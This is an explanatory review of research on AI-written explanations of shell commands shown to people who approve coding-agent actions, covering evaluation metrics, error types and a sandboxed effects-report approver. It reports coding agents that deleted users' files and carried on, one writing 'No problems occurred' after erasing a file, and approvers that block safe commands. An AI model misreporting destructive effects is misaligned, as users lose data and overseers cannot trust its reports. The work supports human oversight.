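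Deng and colleagues use two similar-looking commands to show why analysts need help. Both open a network connection to another machine and give it the number 137. One then requests that machine's health status and searches the reply for "ok". The other creates a reverse shell, which connects a shell to the network so that whoever is at the far end can run commands on the victim's computer.

Raconteur explains the reverse shell one part at a time, much as a rule-based explainer would. It then adds a summary, which warns that the command is meant to give a remote host access to a shell.

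Raconteur is built on ChatGLM2-6B, an open-source model that works in Chinese and English. The model has 6 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Deng and colleagues wanted a model that companies could run themselves, because commands often contain private information such as internal addresses.

They fine-tuned ChatGLM2-6B (trained it further on examples of one task) on 90 percent of their 254,000-sample dataset. The malicious commands come from two public libraries of simulated attacks and a tool that generates reverse shells. The ordinary commands come from NL2Bash, a collection of Bash commands with English descriptions, and The Stack, a large archive of code.

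Nobody had written explanations for all these commands, so Deng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write them. They gave it each command's documentation and any description from the source library. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore had more information than Raconteur would have from the command alone, but Raconteur also learned to copy its style.

#### Looking up unfamiliar commands

A language model's training data may not include a program that a company wrote for its own use. Raconteur can search the company's documentation for relevant passages and take them as input along with the command. For the search, Deng and colleagues trained a small model on the manual pages of 1,662 programs to recognise whether a passage matches a command.

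On test pairs, the retriever scored an AUC of 0.981, meaning it would rank a related passage above an unrelated one about 98 percent of the time. Four existing models averaged 0.858. The retriever is therefore good at finding the right passage, but Raconteur could still misread it when writing the explanation.

Deng and colleagues also tried to make Raconteur use the documentation rather than what it had memorized about a program. In some training examples, they replaced the program's name with a random string in both the command and the documentation passage, so the model had to use the passage. Without this training, the model might describe a public program when a company's own program has the same name.

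#### Naming the attack

Raconteur also labels each command with a category from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists 14 tactics, which are attackers' aims, and about 200 techniques for achieving them. Raconteur writes a short description of the command's behaviour, and another model finds the technique whose official description is most similar.

Raconteur identified the right technique for 52.4 percent of the test commands, and the right one was among its top five for 83 percent. GPT-4 identified the right technique for 26 percent. Always guessing the most common technique would have been right for 10.7 percent. Raconteur identified the right tactic for 75 percent of the commands, and GPT-4 did so for 55.5 percent.

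An ATT&CK label can help an analyst look up countermeasures, but it would help an approver much less, because ATT&CK describes what attackers do and has no category for an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake.

### How a wrong explanation can score 0.9

Deng and colleagues marked the explanations mainly with text-overlap metrics, which count the words or phrases that an explanation shares with a reference answer. The simplest is ROUGE-1. In its basic form, it is:

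ROUGE-1 = words shared with the reference ÷ words in the reference

Take the command `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, with this reference answer:

"Deletes all files ending in .tmp under the current directory"

Suppose an explainer writes:

"Finds all files ending in .tmp under the current directory"

The reference has ten words, and the explanation shares nine of them, so ROUGE-1 is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. Some versions also divide by the length of the explanation and combine the two results, but both texts have ten words, so the score stays the same. An approver who read this explanation would expect the command to list files, and would lose those files by approving it.

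Now suppose another explainer writes:

"Removes every .tmp file in this folder and its subfolders"

This explanation is correct and arguably clearer than the reference. But it shares only "in" and ".tmp" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.2. A version of ROUGE-1 that treats "file" and "files" as the same word would score it 0.3.

Metrics that compare longer phrases have the same problem. For each run length from one to four words, BLEU-4 calculates the share of the explanation's runs that also appear in the reference. For the explanation that begins with "Finds", the shares are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7. The score is the fourth root of their product, which is 0.88. The correct explanation has no two-word run in common with the reference, so it scores zero.

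METEOR, another metric that Deng and colleagues used, accepts synonyms, so it could match "Removes" with "Deletes". This would raise the correct explanation's score, but the wrong one would still match nine of the ten words, and METEOR does not account for the fact that the tenth determines whether the files are deleted.

### What Raconteur's scores measured

Researchers usually multiply these scores by 100. Here are the ROUGE-1 results for Raconteur, for ChatGLM2-6B before fine-tuning and for two OpenAI models:

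| Explainer | Malicious commands | Ordinary commands | 200 checked samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raconteur | 68.9 | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48.7 | 54.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4 | 45.5 | 51.8 | 54.4 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 42.5 | 50.5 | 55.7 |

Four computer science researchers had inspected the reference answers for the 200 checked samples and corrected them where necessary. This makes the references more trustworthy, but a program still marked Raconteur's explanations. Its score of 69.6 is therefore not the percentage of explanations that experts found correct.

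The ranking of the other models is suspicious. GPT-4, which Deng and colleagues call the most powerful commercial model of the time, scores lower than GPT-3.5-Turbo in every column and lower than ChatGLM2-6B on the checked samples. It would be surprising if GPT-4 were really worse than either at interpreting shell commands.

A more likely reason for GPT-3.5-Turbo's higher score is that it wrote the reference answers. Deng and colleagues tested the models on the original questions used to get those answers, then on reworded versions. On the original questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 61.2 and GPT-4 scored 50.3. On the reworded ones, they scored 45.9 and 45.3. Rewording a question doesn't change what a model knows about Bash, so most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead must have come from how it phrased its answers or how much detail it gave.

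Raconteur's score fell only slightly, from 70.4 to 68.5. It had trained on many wordings of the questions, which makes it more convenient to use. But it had also trained on answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, so some of its lead over GPT-4 probably reflects a similar style, though the metrics can't show how much.

The test commands are also a biased sample. Nearly half of the malicious ones are reverse shells, which an approver will seldom see. The ordinary ones come from *NL2Bash* (2018), which left out commands with redirection, variable assignments or compound statements because a reader needs context to interpret them. That rule would have excluded the earlier example of a `sort` command that erases its own input, since it uses redirection. An explainer could do well on the test commands and still fail on many that an approver most needs help with.

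### Students and a model as judges

Deng and colleagues also had 52 computer science students rate explanations of 20 malicious and 20 ordinary commands. About a third of the students had up to three years of shell experience, and roughly a quarter had more than seven. The students scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it helped them understand the command's details and intent and decide whether it was malicious. They also rated its correctness.

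For malicious commands, the students rated Raconteur highest on all four questions. For ordinary commands, they rated GPT-4 slightly higher on details and correctness, although Raconteur had scored 17.5 points higher on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap. Agents mostly propose ordinary commands, so those ratings matter more to approvers. They also suggest that the large gap in ROUGE-1 scores reflected little difference in quality.

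The correctness ratings aren't fully independent of GPT-3.5-Turbo either, because the students judged each explanation against the reference answer. If the reference was wrong, a student with little shell experience might have marked down a correct explanation.

When the students chose between two explanations, they generally preferred Raconteur's. They said they liked detailed, well-structured explanations and explicit warnings. These preferences are useful for designing an explainer, but a long explanation with clear headings can be wrong, and students who preferred it for its layout might not have noticed the errors.

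Deng and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful for a decision. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo classify each command as malicious or benign from the explanation alone. It classified 70.8 percent of the commands correctly with GPT-4's explanations and 81.8 percent with Raconteur's.

Recall, the share of malicious commands that the judge caught, differed more. It was 79.2 percent with Raconteur's explanations, 59.8 percent with GPT-4's, and about 47 percent with those from ChatGLM2-6B before fine-tuning.

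This is a better test than counting words, because an explanation that leaves out the dangerous part should lead the judge to the wrong answer. But the judge was a language model. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) label the test "use LLM as analyst" in *Raconteur*, the slides for their talk at the NDSS security conference. A human analyst could reread the command, ask a colleague or notice that an explanation made no sense.

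The test also favours explainers that assess whether a command is malicious. Suppose GPT-4 wrote "Opens a connection to a remote host and attaches a shell to it", and Raconteur wrote the same but added that this could be malicious. Both explanations would be accurate, but Raconteur's would be easier for GPT-3.5-Turbo to classify. Deng and colleagues designed Raconteur to point out malicious attempts, so part of its advantage may come from warnings instead of more accurate descriptions.

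"Benign" is also the wrong standard for an approver, because a perfect classifier would label `rm -r build` benign whenever an agent proposed it in good faith, even if the folder held files the user needed.

The tested models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and ChatGLM2-6B, are also several generations behind those in current coding agents, so 59.8 percent is not a reliable estimate of the recall an approver can expect today. The figures still show that in 2024 a small model with specialised training could explain attacks better than a leading general one.

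### Newer models, rated by people

The most recent general test, by Yu and colleagues, included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in the first half of 2025. There appears to be no general accuracy test of command explanations that uses a model released in 2026.

Bash-Commenter is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Part of its training is meant to teach it to handle small changes that reverse a command's meaning. A program alters one element of a command, for example changing `head -n 5`, which shows the first five lines of a file, to `tail -n 5`, which shows the last five. Another model describes both versions, and Bash-Commenter learns to prefer the description of the original command over that of the altered one. Because the two descriptions are nearly identical, it has to learn which word goes with which option.

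Leaving out this step lowered the BLEU-4 score for one-line commands from 33.4 to 23.0. BLEU-4 measures overlap with reference comments, so the drop doesn't show whether the step made the comments more accurate or just closer to the references.

GPT-4.1's results clearly show the weakness of BLEU-4. On one-line commands, the model scored 2.67, against 29.13 for the four-year-old BashExplainer. The reference comments are about a dozen words long, and GPT-4.1 tends to write more. Yu and colleagues also looked at individual comments, including some for a command that generates unique identifiers. BashExplainer's comment described the command as listing file names, and HBCom's included a nonexistent step that calculated file sizes. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4.1's comment technically accurate, though they thought it focused too much on the mechanism.

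The professionals didn't rate GPT-4.1 or Claude on one-line commands, but they did rate both on 100 multi-line scripts:

| Explainer | BLEU-4 | Rated 3 or 4 for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Bash-Commenter | 22.15 | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.89 | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.50 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.03 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11.17 | 58% |

Bash-Commenter's BLEU-4 score is almost twice as high as GPT-4.1's, but by the professionals' ratings it did better on only four scripts in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The DeepSeek model has a slightly higher BLEU-4 score than GPT-4.1, but the professionals rated it nine points lower.

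The 69 percent for GPT-4.1 is probably the most useful single figure in this literature, because it comes from experienced people judging a fairly recent general-purpose model. About three in ten of its explanations got a poor mark for correctness, and it got the top mark for only 28 of the 100 scripts.

An approver wouldn't necessarily get a wrong explanation for three commands in ten. A script has many steps that a model can get wrong, and it would probably do better on a single command like `rm -r build`. Newer models may also do better. But the raters judged whole explanations, so one rated 3 could still be wrong about the one line that deletes something.

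#### Leaving out and making up

To find out what kinds of mistakes Bash-Commenter makes, two experts sorted 100 of its faulty comments by their main error:

| Main error | One-line commands | Multi-line scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what an option does | 38% | 18% |
| Misunderstands the purpose of a command | 24% | 28% |
| Leaves out important details of the logic | 16% | 34% |
| Too general | 10% | 12% |
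| Invents something that isn't there | 8% | 6% |
| Poor language | 4% | 2% |

Just over half of the errors were missing options or details, both for one-line commands and for scripts. Invented claims were much rarer, so an approver who watches only for them would miss most of the mistakes in this sample.

These percentages are rough. Yu and colleagues say they took 50 faulty comments on one-line commands and 50 on scripts from the human evaluation, but their table of ratings has only 41 and 27, respectively. It isn't clear where the others came from. The analysis also covers only Bash-Commenter, and a larger model might make different mistakes.

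GPT-4.1 also leaves things out. Its explanation of one test command didn't mention the `-print0` option of `find` or the `-0` option of `xargs`. These options separate file names with a character that can't occur in a name, so a space or line break in a name does no harm. The `xargs rm` command in the earlier GNU example lacks this protection. An explanation that omits the two options would describe the safe and unsafe commands equally well.

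### Checking meaning by running commands

Researchers who work on the reverse task, turning English instructions into Bash, face a similar marking problem, because two commands can look different and do the same thing, and a small change to a command can change what it does. They can check meaning better by running the commands and comparing what happens.

In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) ran the model's command and a known correct one in identical isolated environments, then compared the changes to the files. They used a language model to compare the printed output, because correct commands can print the same information in different formats. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report how much disk space a folder uses, but the second uses more readable units. With this method, they could tell whether two commands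 were equivalent about 95 percent of the time.

Models do worse when the commands aren't run. Westenfelder and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers asked GPT-4 to score how similar two Bash commands were from their text. GPT-4 couldn't reliably identify equivalent commands because it couldn't work out what they would do when run.

Westenfelder and colleagues also discuss CodeSift, which checks a command by having a model describe it in English and comparing the description with the original request. They object that describing a command accurately is as hard as writing one, so a wrong description can make a wrong command look right. An approver who compares an explanation with what they wanted is doing much the same thing as CodeSift.

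Reference answers can be wrong too. Westenfelder and colleagues checked 224 pairs of instructions and commands that earlier researchers had picked by hand from NL2Bash. They found faults in the instruction, command or test environment of 102 pairs, and another 11 were duplicates. Raconteur's ordinary commands also come from NL2Bash. If some of the NL2Bash descriptions are wrong, a correct explanation can lose points because it doesn't match them.

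Researchers could adapt this method to test explanations. They would give a person or model the explanation without the command, ask for a command that does what it describes, and run the new command and the original on separate copies of the same folder. Given "Finds all files ending in .tmp under the current directory", the person or model would write a command that lists files. The original command would delete the `.tmp` files and the new one would not, so the explanation that scored 0.9 on ROUGE-1 would fail.

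The result would depend on what was in the test folder. The explanation "Deletes the .tmp files in this folder" leaves out that `find` also searches subfolders. If the test folder had no subfolders, both commands would delete the same files and the explanation would pass. To catch the mistake, the researchers would have to anticipate it and put a `.tmp` file in a subfolder.

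## How do explanations omit or misstate destructive effects, and how often?

There appears to be no published figure for how often the explanation on an approval prompt leaves out a destructive effect. The closest measure is a completeness rating from Yu and colleagues, who asked professionals whether each explanation covered all the key elements of a script. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each got a poor mark (1 or 2 out of 4) on 31 of 100 scripts. The ratings don't distinguish an explanation that leaves out a deletion from one that leaves out how the script sorts its output.

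Other studies of shell commands don't measure how often explanations omit or misstate destructive effects. Deng and colleagues write that general-purpose models tend to hallucinate when they explain shell commands, but their recall figures concern attacks. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests what automated approvers block, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval interfaces in a user study. Approval decisions are a poor measure of an explanation's accuracy, because an approver can refuse a command despite a bad explanation or approve it despite a good one.

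So far, there is only indirect evidence of how often explanations omit or misstate destructive effects, mostly from studies of ordinary program code. The ways an explanation can fail are easier to identify, since anyone can run a command in a scratch folder and see what it does.

### Five commands and five faulty explanations

The explanations in this table are made-up illustrations, not the output of any model.

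| Command | Faulty explanation | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| `rsync -a --delete photos/ backup/` | "Copies new photos to the backup" | Also deletes everything in `backup` that isn't in `photos` |
| `git clean -fdx` | "Deletes untracked files" | Also deletes files the project tells Git to ignore, such as `.env` |
| `sort names.txt > names.txt` | "Sorts the list of names" | Empties the list |
| `rm -rf $OLD/*` | "Deletes the contents of the old folder" | If `OLD` is empty, deletes whatever the user can delete on the whole disk |
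| `git fetch && git checkout main && git reset --hard origin/main` | "Gets the latest version of the project" | Also discards edits that the user hasn't committed |

`rsync` copies files between folders, and `--delete` removes anything in the destination that isn't in the source. Suppose the user accidentally deleted an album from `photos` last week. The backup now holds the only copy, and this command deletes it. The explanation in the table omits the deletion. An explanation that does mention a deletion can still get the target wrong. An approver who believes "Copies the photos and deletes the originals" will worry about `photos` instead of the backup.

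An agent might describe the purpose of `git clean -fdx` instead of its effect, and a separate explainer can mislead the approver too. "Deletes untracked files" is true, since Git doesn't normally track ignored files, but it doesn't make clear that the command deletes ignored files such as `.env`. The same description fits `git clean -fd`, which leaves ignored files alone, so an approver who knows that command would expect `.env` to be kept.

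The explanation of the `sort` command describes what the command's author intended. That explanation would be correct for `sort -o names.txt names.txt`, which reads the whole file before writing to it. As with the misplaced `-delete` in the `find` example, each part of the command is ordinary, and the damage comes from the order in which the steps run.

The `rm` explanation is harder to classify, because it is right whenever `OLD` contains the name of the old folder. To be right every time, it would need a condition, such as "or everything on the disk if `OLD` is empty". Changing `$OLD` to `${OLD:?}` removes the need for that condition, since Bash then stops with an error if the variable is empty.

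The last explanation covers only the first two steps of its command. `git fetch` downloads the newest version, and `git checkout main` switches to the main branch, which Git refuses to do if the switch would overwrite uncommitted edits. The omitted step, `git reset --hard`, has no such check and discards uncommitted edits to tracked files.

### When the code changes and the summary doesn't

The best recent evidence on why explanations go wrong comes from code summaries, which describe program code for developers. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) had a model explain a program in plain English. They then made one small change to what the program did and asked again in a fresh session. The model passed if a person comparing the two summaries could tell what had changed.

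GPT-4 passed on 49.3 percent of 150 altered versions of 50 short Python programs, and the much newer GPT-5.2 passed on 85.3 percent. GPT-5.2 did best when the researchers had changed a value, such as a number (92 percent), and worst when they had removed, repeated or moved a statement (76 percent). Putting `-delete` in the wrong place in a `find` command is a change of the second kind.

These figures come from one annotator's judgments. They probably also make the models look better than they are, because the annotator had two summaries to compare and knew that something had changed, while an approver gets one explanation and no hint that anything is unusual.

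Some summaries failed because they were too general. In one program, Khatib and colleagues took a line that returned an item's number and made it return nothing, which would crash the program. GPT-4's summaries of both versions were accurate, but neither mentioned the returned number, so readers could not have learned of the fault from them.

Other summaries were false. The researchers deleted a line that advances a counter in merge sort, a standard sorting method, and altered a function called `get_min` so that it no longer returned the smallest item in a collection. GPT-4 still described what such code normally does, writing that the counter advanced and that `get_min` returned the smallest item.

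#### Too few words

Developers often ask models to explain commands with the kind of generality that made the true summaries useless. larpshell, a small open-source tool, instructs its model to explain a command in "a single simple sentence, focusing on the main purpose and key flags". The main purpose of the `rsync` command is to copy photos. A model could well treat `--delete` as a key flag, and the prompt also tells it to be specific about what the command affects and to classify the command's safety. Even so, the model could easily leave out the deletion to keep the sentence short.

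Claude Code's limit of five to ten words is even tighter, but it still leaves room to mention a destructive effect. "Update to latest main, discarding all uncommitted edits" describes the three-step Git command in eight words and includes what the approver most needs to know, that uncommitted edits will be lost. A word limit forces the model to leave details out, and destructive effects can be among them when the instruction doesn't mention them.

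Simply asking for longer explanations has a drawback. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working with a coding agent, participants looked for and read the agent's explanations after 39 percent of its responses, but five of them complained that the explanations were too wordy. The explanations also sometimes lacked details people needed. An approver could easily end up with a paragraph that describes every `rsync` option without emphasizing the ones that delete files.

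#### The usual meaning of a command

People often run `git clean -fdx` to get a fresh build, and tutorials and forum answers describe it that way. A model trained on those texts may well describe the command as a way to clear out build files, much as GPT-4 described the usual merge sort. This is a plausible cause of misstatements, though nobody seems to have tested it on commands.

GPT-5.2's improvement may not help much here. In over 48 percent of the cases where it detected a change, it described the altered code as a bug or otherwise wrong. Khatib and colleagues suggest that it may succeed by spotting departures from standard patterns. That would help with `sort names.txt > names.txt`, a well-known mistake. But `git clean -fdx` and `rsync --delete` work as designed, so there is no bug to spot, and whether they are harmful depends on what is in the folder.

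### Trusting names

A model can also wrongly infer what code does from its name. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Java method called `getJobID`, which accepts the name of a job and always returns -1. A model described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job. The code doesn't use a database, so the model must have inferred those steps from the method's name.

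Shell commands often contain names like that. `rm -r cache` sounds safe because programs can usually rebuild a cache, but a folder named `cache` may hold something else, just as the `build` folder in the earlier example held packaging scripts.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, measured how strongly names affect a model's reading of code. They took a piece of code and replaced its names with names from an unrelated piece, without changing what it did. The model then had to choose between a description of the real code and a description of the code that had supplied the names:

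| Model | Original names | Placeholder names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |

The placeholders were meaningless names like `var0`. Three of the four models did almost as well with them as with the original names, so they could evidently work out the answer from the code. With misleading names, they got about a quarter of the answers wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had practically stopped using the code. All four models are old, and misleading names may affect current models less.

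However, Shen and colleagues also asked models what type of data a variable held in 317 cases where the surrounding code settled the question. Changing the variable's name, even to a misleading one, changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points. This suggests that a model explaining `rm -r cache` will get the deletion right, because `rm` is in the command, but is more likely to be wrong about what `cache` contains, because it has only the name to go on.

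Other words in a command can mislead too. Khatib and colleagues took a program that printed each customer's name and wallet balance and changed it to print the contents of the customer's shopping cart, but left the label "Wallet:" in place. GPT-4 still described the program as listing wallet balances. A shell equivalent would be `echo "Clearing cache" && rm -r data`, which prints "Clearing cache" but deletes `data`. Agents often add such messages to long commands to make the output easier to follow, but the messages describe the command's intended effect, which may differ from its actual effect.

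Removing the names altogether can stop a model from recognizing what a program does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) removed them from a program that plays Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognized the game in the original code, but without the names it could only describe the program line by line. Across a set of such programs, its average score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, with GPT-4o itself as the judge. On short puzzle solutions, where names mean little to begin with, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

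Le and colleagues treat the line-by-line narration as a failure because it loses the program's purpose. It might still serve an approver better than a summary, because an account of each step would include the step that deletes something. "Gets the latest version of the project" captures the purpose but omits the deletion.

### How much carries over to commands

In a study by Maharaj and colleagues, Java experts checked 411 summaries written by seven open models and found a false description in 130 of them, or 31.6 percent. The experts didn't mark omissions, so the figure leaves out the most common kind of error in Yu and colleagues' sample. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and an approver's agent will be using a much better one.

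The experts labelled 9,933 descriptions of individual items, such as variables and functions, and marked only 303 of them (3 percent) as wrong. Because each summary contained about two dozen descriptions on average, nearly a third of the summaries still had at least one mistake. Making an explanation longer can prevent omissions, but it also gives the model more chances to misstate something.

Commands are much shorter than the code in these studies, and an `rm` command has very little complexity, so they should be easier to explain. Khatib and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 324 altered versions of 12 larger programs. It passed 76.5 percent of the time when the program was a single function and 17.3 percent when the program had several parts running at once. Maharaj and colleagues attribute 52.1 percent of the errors in their sample to complex code and 13.2 percent to misleading names.

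In other ways, commands are harder to explain than functions. A function usually contains its own logic, so a model can work out what it does by reading it carefully. But the `x` in `git clean -fdx` is defined in a manual, and a model that fails to recall its meaning correctly can't work it out by rereading the command. This matters less for well-known programs than for obscure ones.

Shen and colleagues could rename everything in a function without changing its behaviour, but the names in a shell command identify its targets. For example, `rm -r build` and `rm -r src` delete different files. A model should therefore take the name into account when explaining the command, but it would be a mistake to treat the name as evidence of what the folder contains.

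The summaries in these studies could also be far longer than an approval prompt allows. Khatib and colleagues set no word limit, and Maharaj and colleagues asked for a detailed account in three parts. A ten-word explanation will probably omit more than these summaries did and misstate less.

For these reasons, the 14.7 percent of changes that GPT-5.2 missed is a poor estimate of the share of deletions that an approver won't be told about. That share could be close to zero for a bare `rm` and higher than 14.7 percent for an option like `-x` in a longer command that is explained in five words.

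### A test that would give a rate

The missing test would start with pairs of similar-looking commands in which only one is destructive. For example, `git clean -fdx` deletes files, while `git clean -ndx` only lists them. Similarly, `sort names.txt > names.txt` empties `names.txt`, while `sort names.txt > sorted.txt` leaves it intact. An explainer that relies on whether a command is generally considered destructive will describe both commands in a pair the same way and get one wrong.

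Yu and colleagues' training method already produces pairs like these by changing one element of a command at a time. To choose the changes, they studied 856 Stack Overflow posts from before ChatGPT and found that five kinds of edit covered 73.4 percent of the errors. The most common was deleting an option (28.7 percent), followed by changing an argument (22.1 percent). Researchers could use the same five kinds, giving more weight to those that destroy files.

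Some pairs of cases should use the same command in different folders. For example, `git clean -fdx` is harmless in a project where it would delete only compiled files, but destructive in one where it would delete a hand-written `.env`. A separate set of cases should cover harm done by code that a command invokes.

#### Finding out what each command does

Researchers should run commands to find out which are harmless, not judge by reading them. Even without `--delete`, `rsync -a photos/ backup/` can overwrite an edited photo in the backup with an older version from `photos`. In *Shall We Approve?*, each proposed command runs once in a saved copy of the workspace while a tracer records its requests to the operating system. For the test, the same setup could produce an effects report listing every file that the command deleted or overwrote. The researchers would then remove from the report any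 file that the user could readily restore from Git or another copy.

Testing a command like `rm -rf $OLD/*` takes at least two sandbox runs, one with the variable set and one with it empty. Testing a command that changes another machine requires a stand-in for that machine. For example, `git push --force` can erase colleagues' work on a shared server, but it would fail and look harmless in a sandbox with no network.

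#### Three scores

The explanations should come from models that coding agents currently use, under the conditions in which approvers see them. That means agent-written descriptions taken from whole sessions, as well as explanations by a separate explainer that gets only the command. It would also be worth running each model with a ten-word limit and without one. Each model would then get three scores:

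Omission rate = destructive commands whose explanation doesn't mention the loss ÷ all destructive commands

Misstatement rate = explanations with a false claim about an effect, its target or its extent ÷ all explanations

False alarm rate = harmless commands whose explanation warns of a loss ÷ all harmless commands

An explainer that ended every explanation with "This may delete files" would have an omission rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100 percent. Such overcaution is a real risk, since *Shall We Approve?* reports that automated approvers working from text block both dangerous commands and their safe counterparts.

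Some explanations will count as both misstatements and omissions. For example, "Copies the photos and deletes the originals" misstates what the command does and doesn't mention the files it deletes from `backup`.

Marking thousands of explanations by hand would be slow. Experts in Maharaj and colleagues' study needed half an hour or more for each summary, partly because they had to look things up. A model could do the marking instead, but the evidence on how well models do this is mixed. Yu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human experts on 93 percent of 100 explanations. When Maharaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o the code and a summary and asked what was wrong, it scored 0.28 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Its average recall for good and bad summaries was 0.50, which a judge could match by giving every summary the same verdict. F1 rose to 0.73 when GPT-4o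 checked the description of each item separately.

An effects report would make the judge's job easier, because it would only have to compare a list of lost files with a sentence or two of explanation. People would still need to check the judge's verdicts, because if 1 percent of explanations omit a loss and the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, most of the omissions it reports will be false alarms.

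### How many commands are enough?

Suppose an explainer describes 300 destructive commands and mentions the loss every time. It would be tempting to conclude that it doesn't make omissions. But if its true omission rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* commands is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An explainer that omits 1 percent of losses has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, chance of getting a perfect score on a test of 300 cases. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a perfect score therefore rules out only omission rates above about 1 percent. For a test of *n* cases, that limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

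| Destructive commands tested, with no omissions | Highest true rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on how many destructive commands an approver sees. Someone who gets ten a week would receive about five explanations a year that don't mention the loss of files. Not all of those omissions would cause harm, since the approver might notice the loss by reading the command or might not need the files.

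Splitting the sample weakens the result further. If the 300 commands are divided equally among the five kinds of error in the earlier table, each kind gets 60. An explainer that made no errors on the 60 `rsync --delete` commands could still be omitting the loss in nearly 5 percent of such cases. To compare two explainers, researchers would need about 2,300 destructive commands for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 1 percent omission rate and a 2 percent one, if each were given different commands. Giving both the same commands could reduce that number.

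These calculations all assume that the commands were sampled independently from those that agents propose. A program could generate 3,000 test commands in seconds by changing the folder name in `rm -r build`, but a model that explains one correctly will probably explain nearly all of them correctly. Researchers would therefore learn about little more than `rm -r` from testing them.

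## What do explanations miss when the harm is not in the command text?

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a project's build files and compile the project again. The agent proposes:

`make clean && make`

`make` runs recipes from a file called `Makefile`, which each project's developers write. `make clean` runs the recipe named "clean", and `make` on its own builds the project. *Shall We Approve?* describes two workspaces in which an agent proposes the same command, `make clean` followed by `make`. In one, the "clean" recipe deletes only the folder `build`, which the second half of the command recreates. In the other, it deletes `src`, which holds the source code, and `.git`, which holds the Git history that people would normally use to restore that code.

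A separate explainer that receives only the command gets the same input in both workspaces, so even a better model would have no basis for explaining the command differently in each. "Removes build files and recompiles the project" is accurate in only one of them. An approver who knew the `rsync` manual could catch a faulty explanation of `rsync --delete` by reading the command, but knowing how `make` works wouldn't tell them what this project's `clean` recipe deletes.

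Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of the reports, they blamed an approval prompt that showed the command but gave the user little idea of its effects. Some of these commands were long and complicated, while others were short, like `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. People choose which accidents to report, so 31 in 290 isn't an estimate of how often prompts fail this way.

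The agent may have no more information about the harm than the user does. In 68 percent of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent had carried on as if nothing was wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. An agent that misses a loss after running a command probably wouldn't have mentioned it in a description written beforehand.

### Running the command before deciding

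*Shall We Approve?* introduces Caper, a system that runs each command first and then decides whether to keep the result. In one test case, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`. This is a compiled program, so neither the agent nor the user can read its code. The program copies the project's files to a `staging` folder, as it should, but also overwrites `src/app.js`.

The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network connection. When the agent proposes `./tool`, Caper saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command there once, without yet giving the agent the output. A tracer logs the program's system calls, such as requests to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. Caper also compares the files before and after the run.

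The full log is too long to be useful. On one set of tasks, the median log for a single command was 62.5 KB, most of it routine work such as loading libraries. Caper reduces this to an effects report with a median size of 0.9 KB. The report keeps lasting changes to files, attempts to use the network, output the user would see, and reads of protected files such as `.env`. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. The report on `./tool` showed that `src/app.js` had shrunk from 29 bytes to 11 and the comment `// removed` had replaced its code.

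An automated approver then receives the report, along with the user's request, the conversation and the command. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the files as the run left them and releases the output, so the command doesn't have to run again. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. Here the approver blocked `./tool` for overwriting a source file, which went beyond deploying the project. The agent then read the deployment script and copied the files itself.

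The snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one. That delay wouldn't burden a person either, but a prompt that waits for an effects report can't appear until the command has finished. A ten-minute build would delay the prompt by ten minutes.

### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

To test Caper, its developers built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had designed. In each task, the user asks for something ordinary, such as formatting the code, and names the tool to run. The tool does the job but also damages a file that the request doesn't mention. Half the tools delete the file and half overwrite it. The harmful step is in a readable script, in a script that a Makefile calls, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program.

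Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code leaves out the harmful step. In one version of the deployment task, the two scripts differ by a single line. Blocking a safe twin is always a mistake, so an automated approver can't do well on both groups by being strict or lenient with everything.

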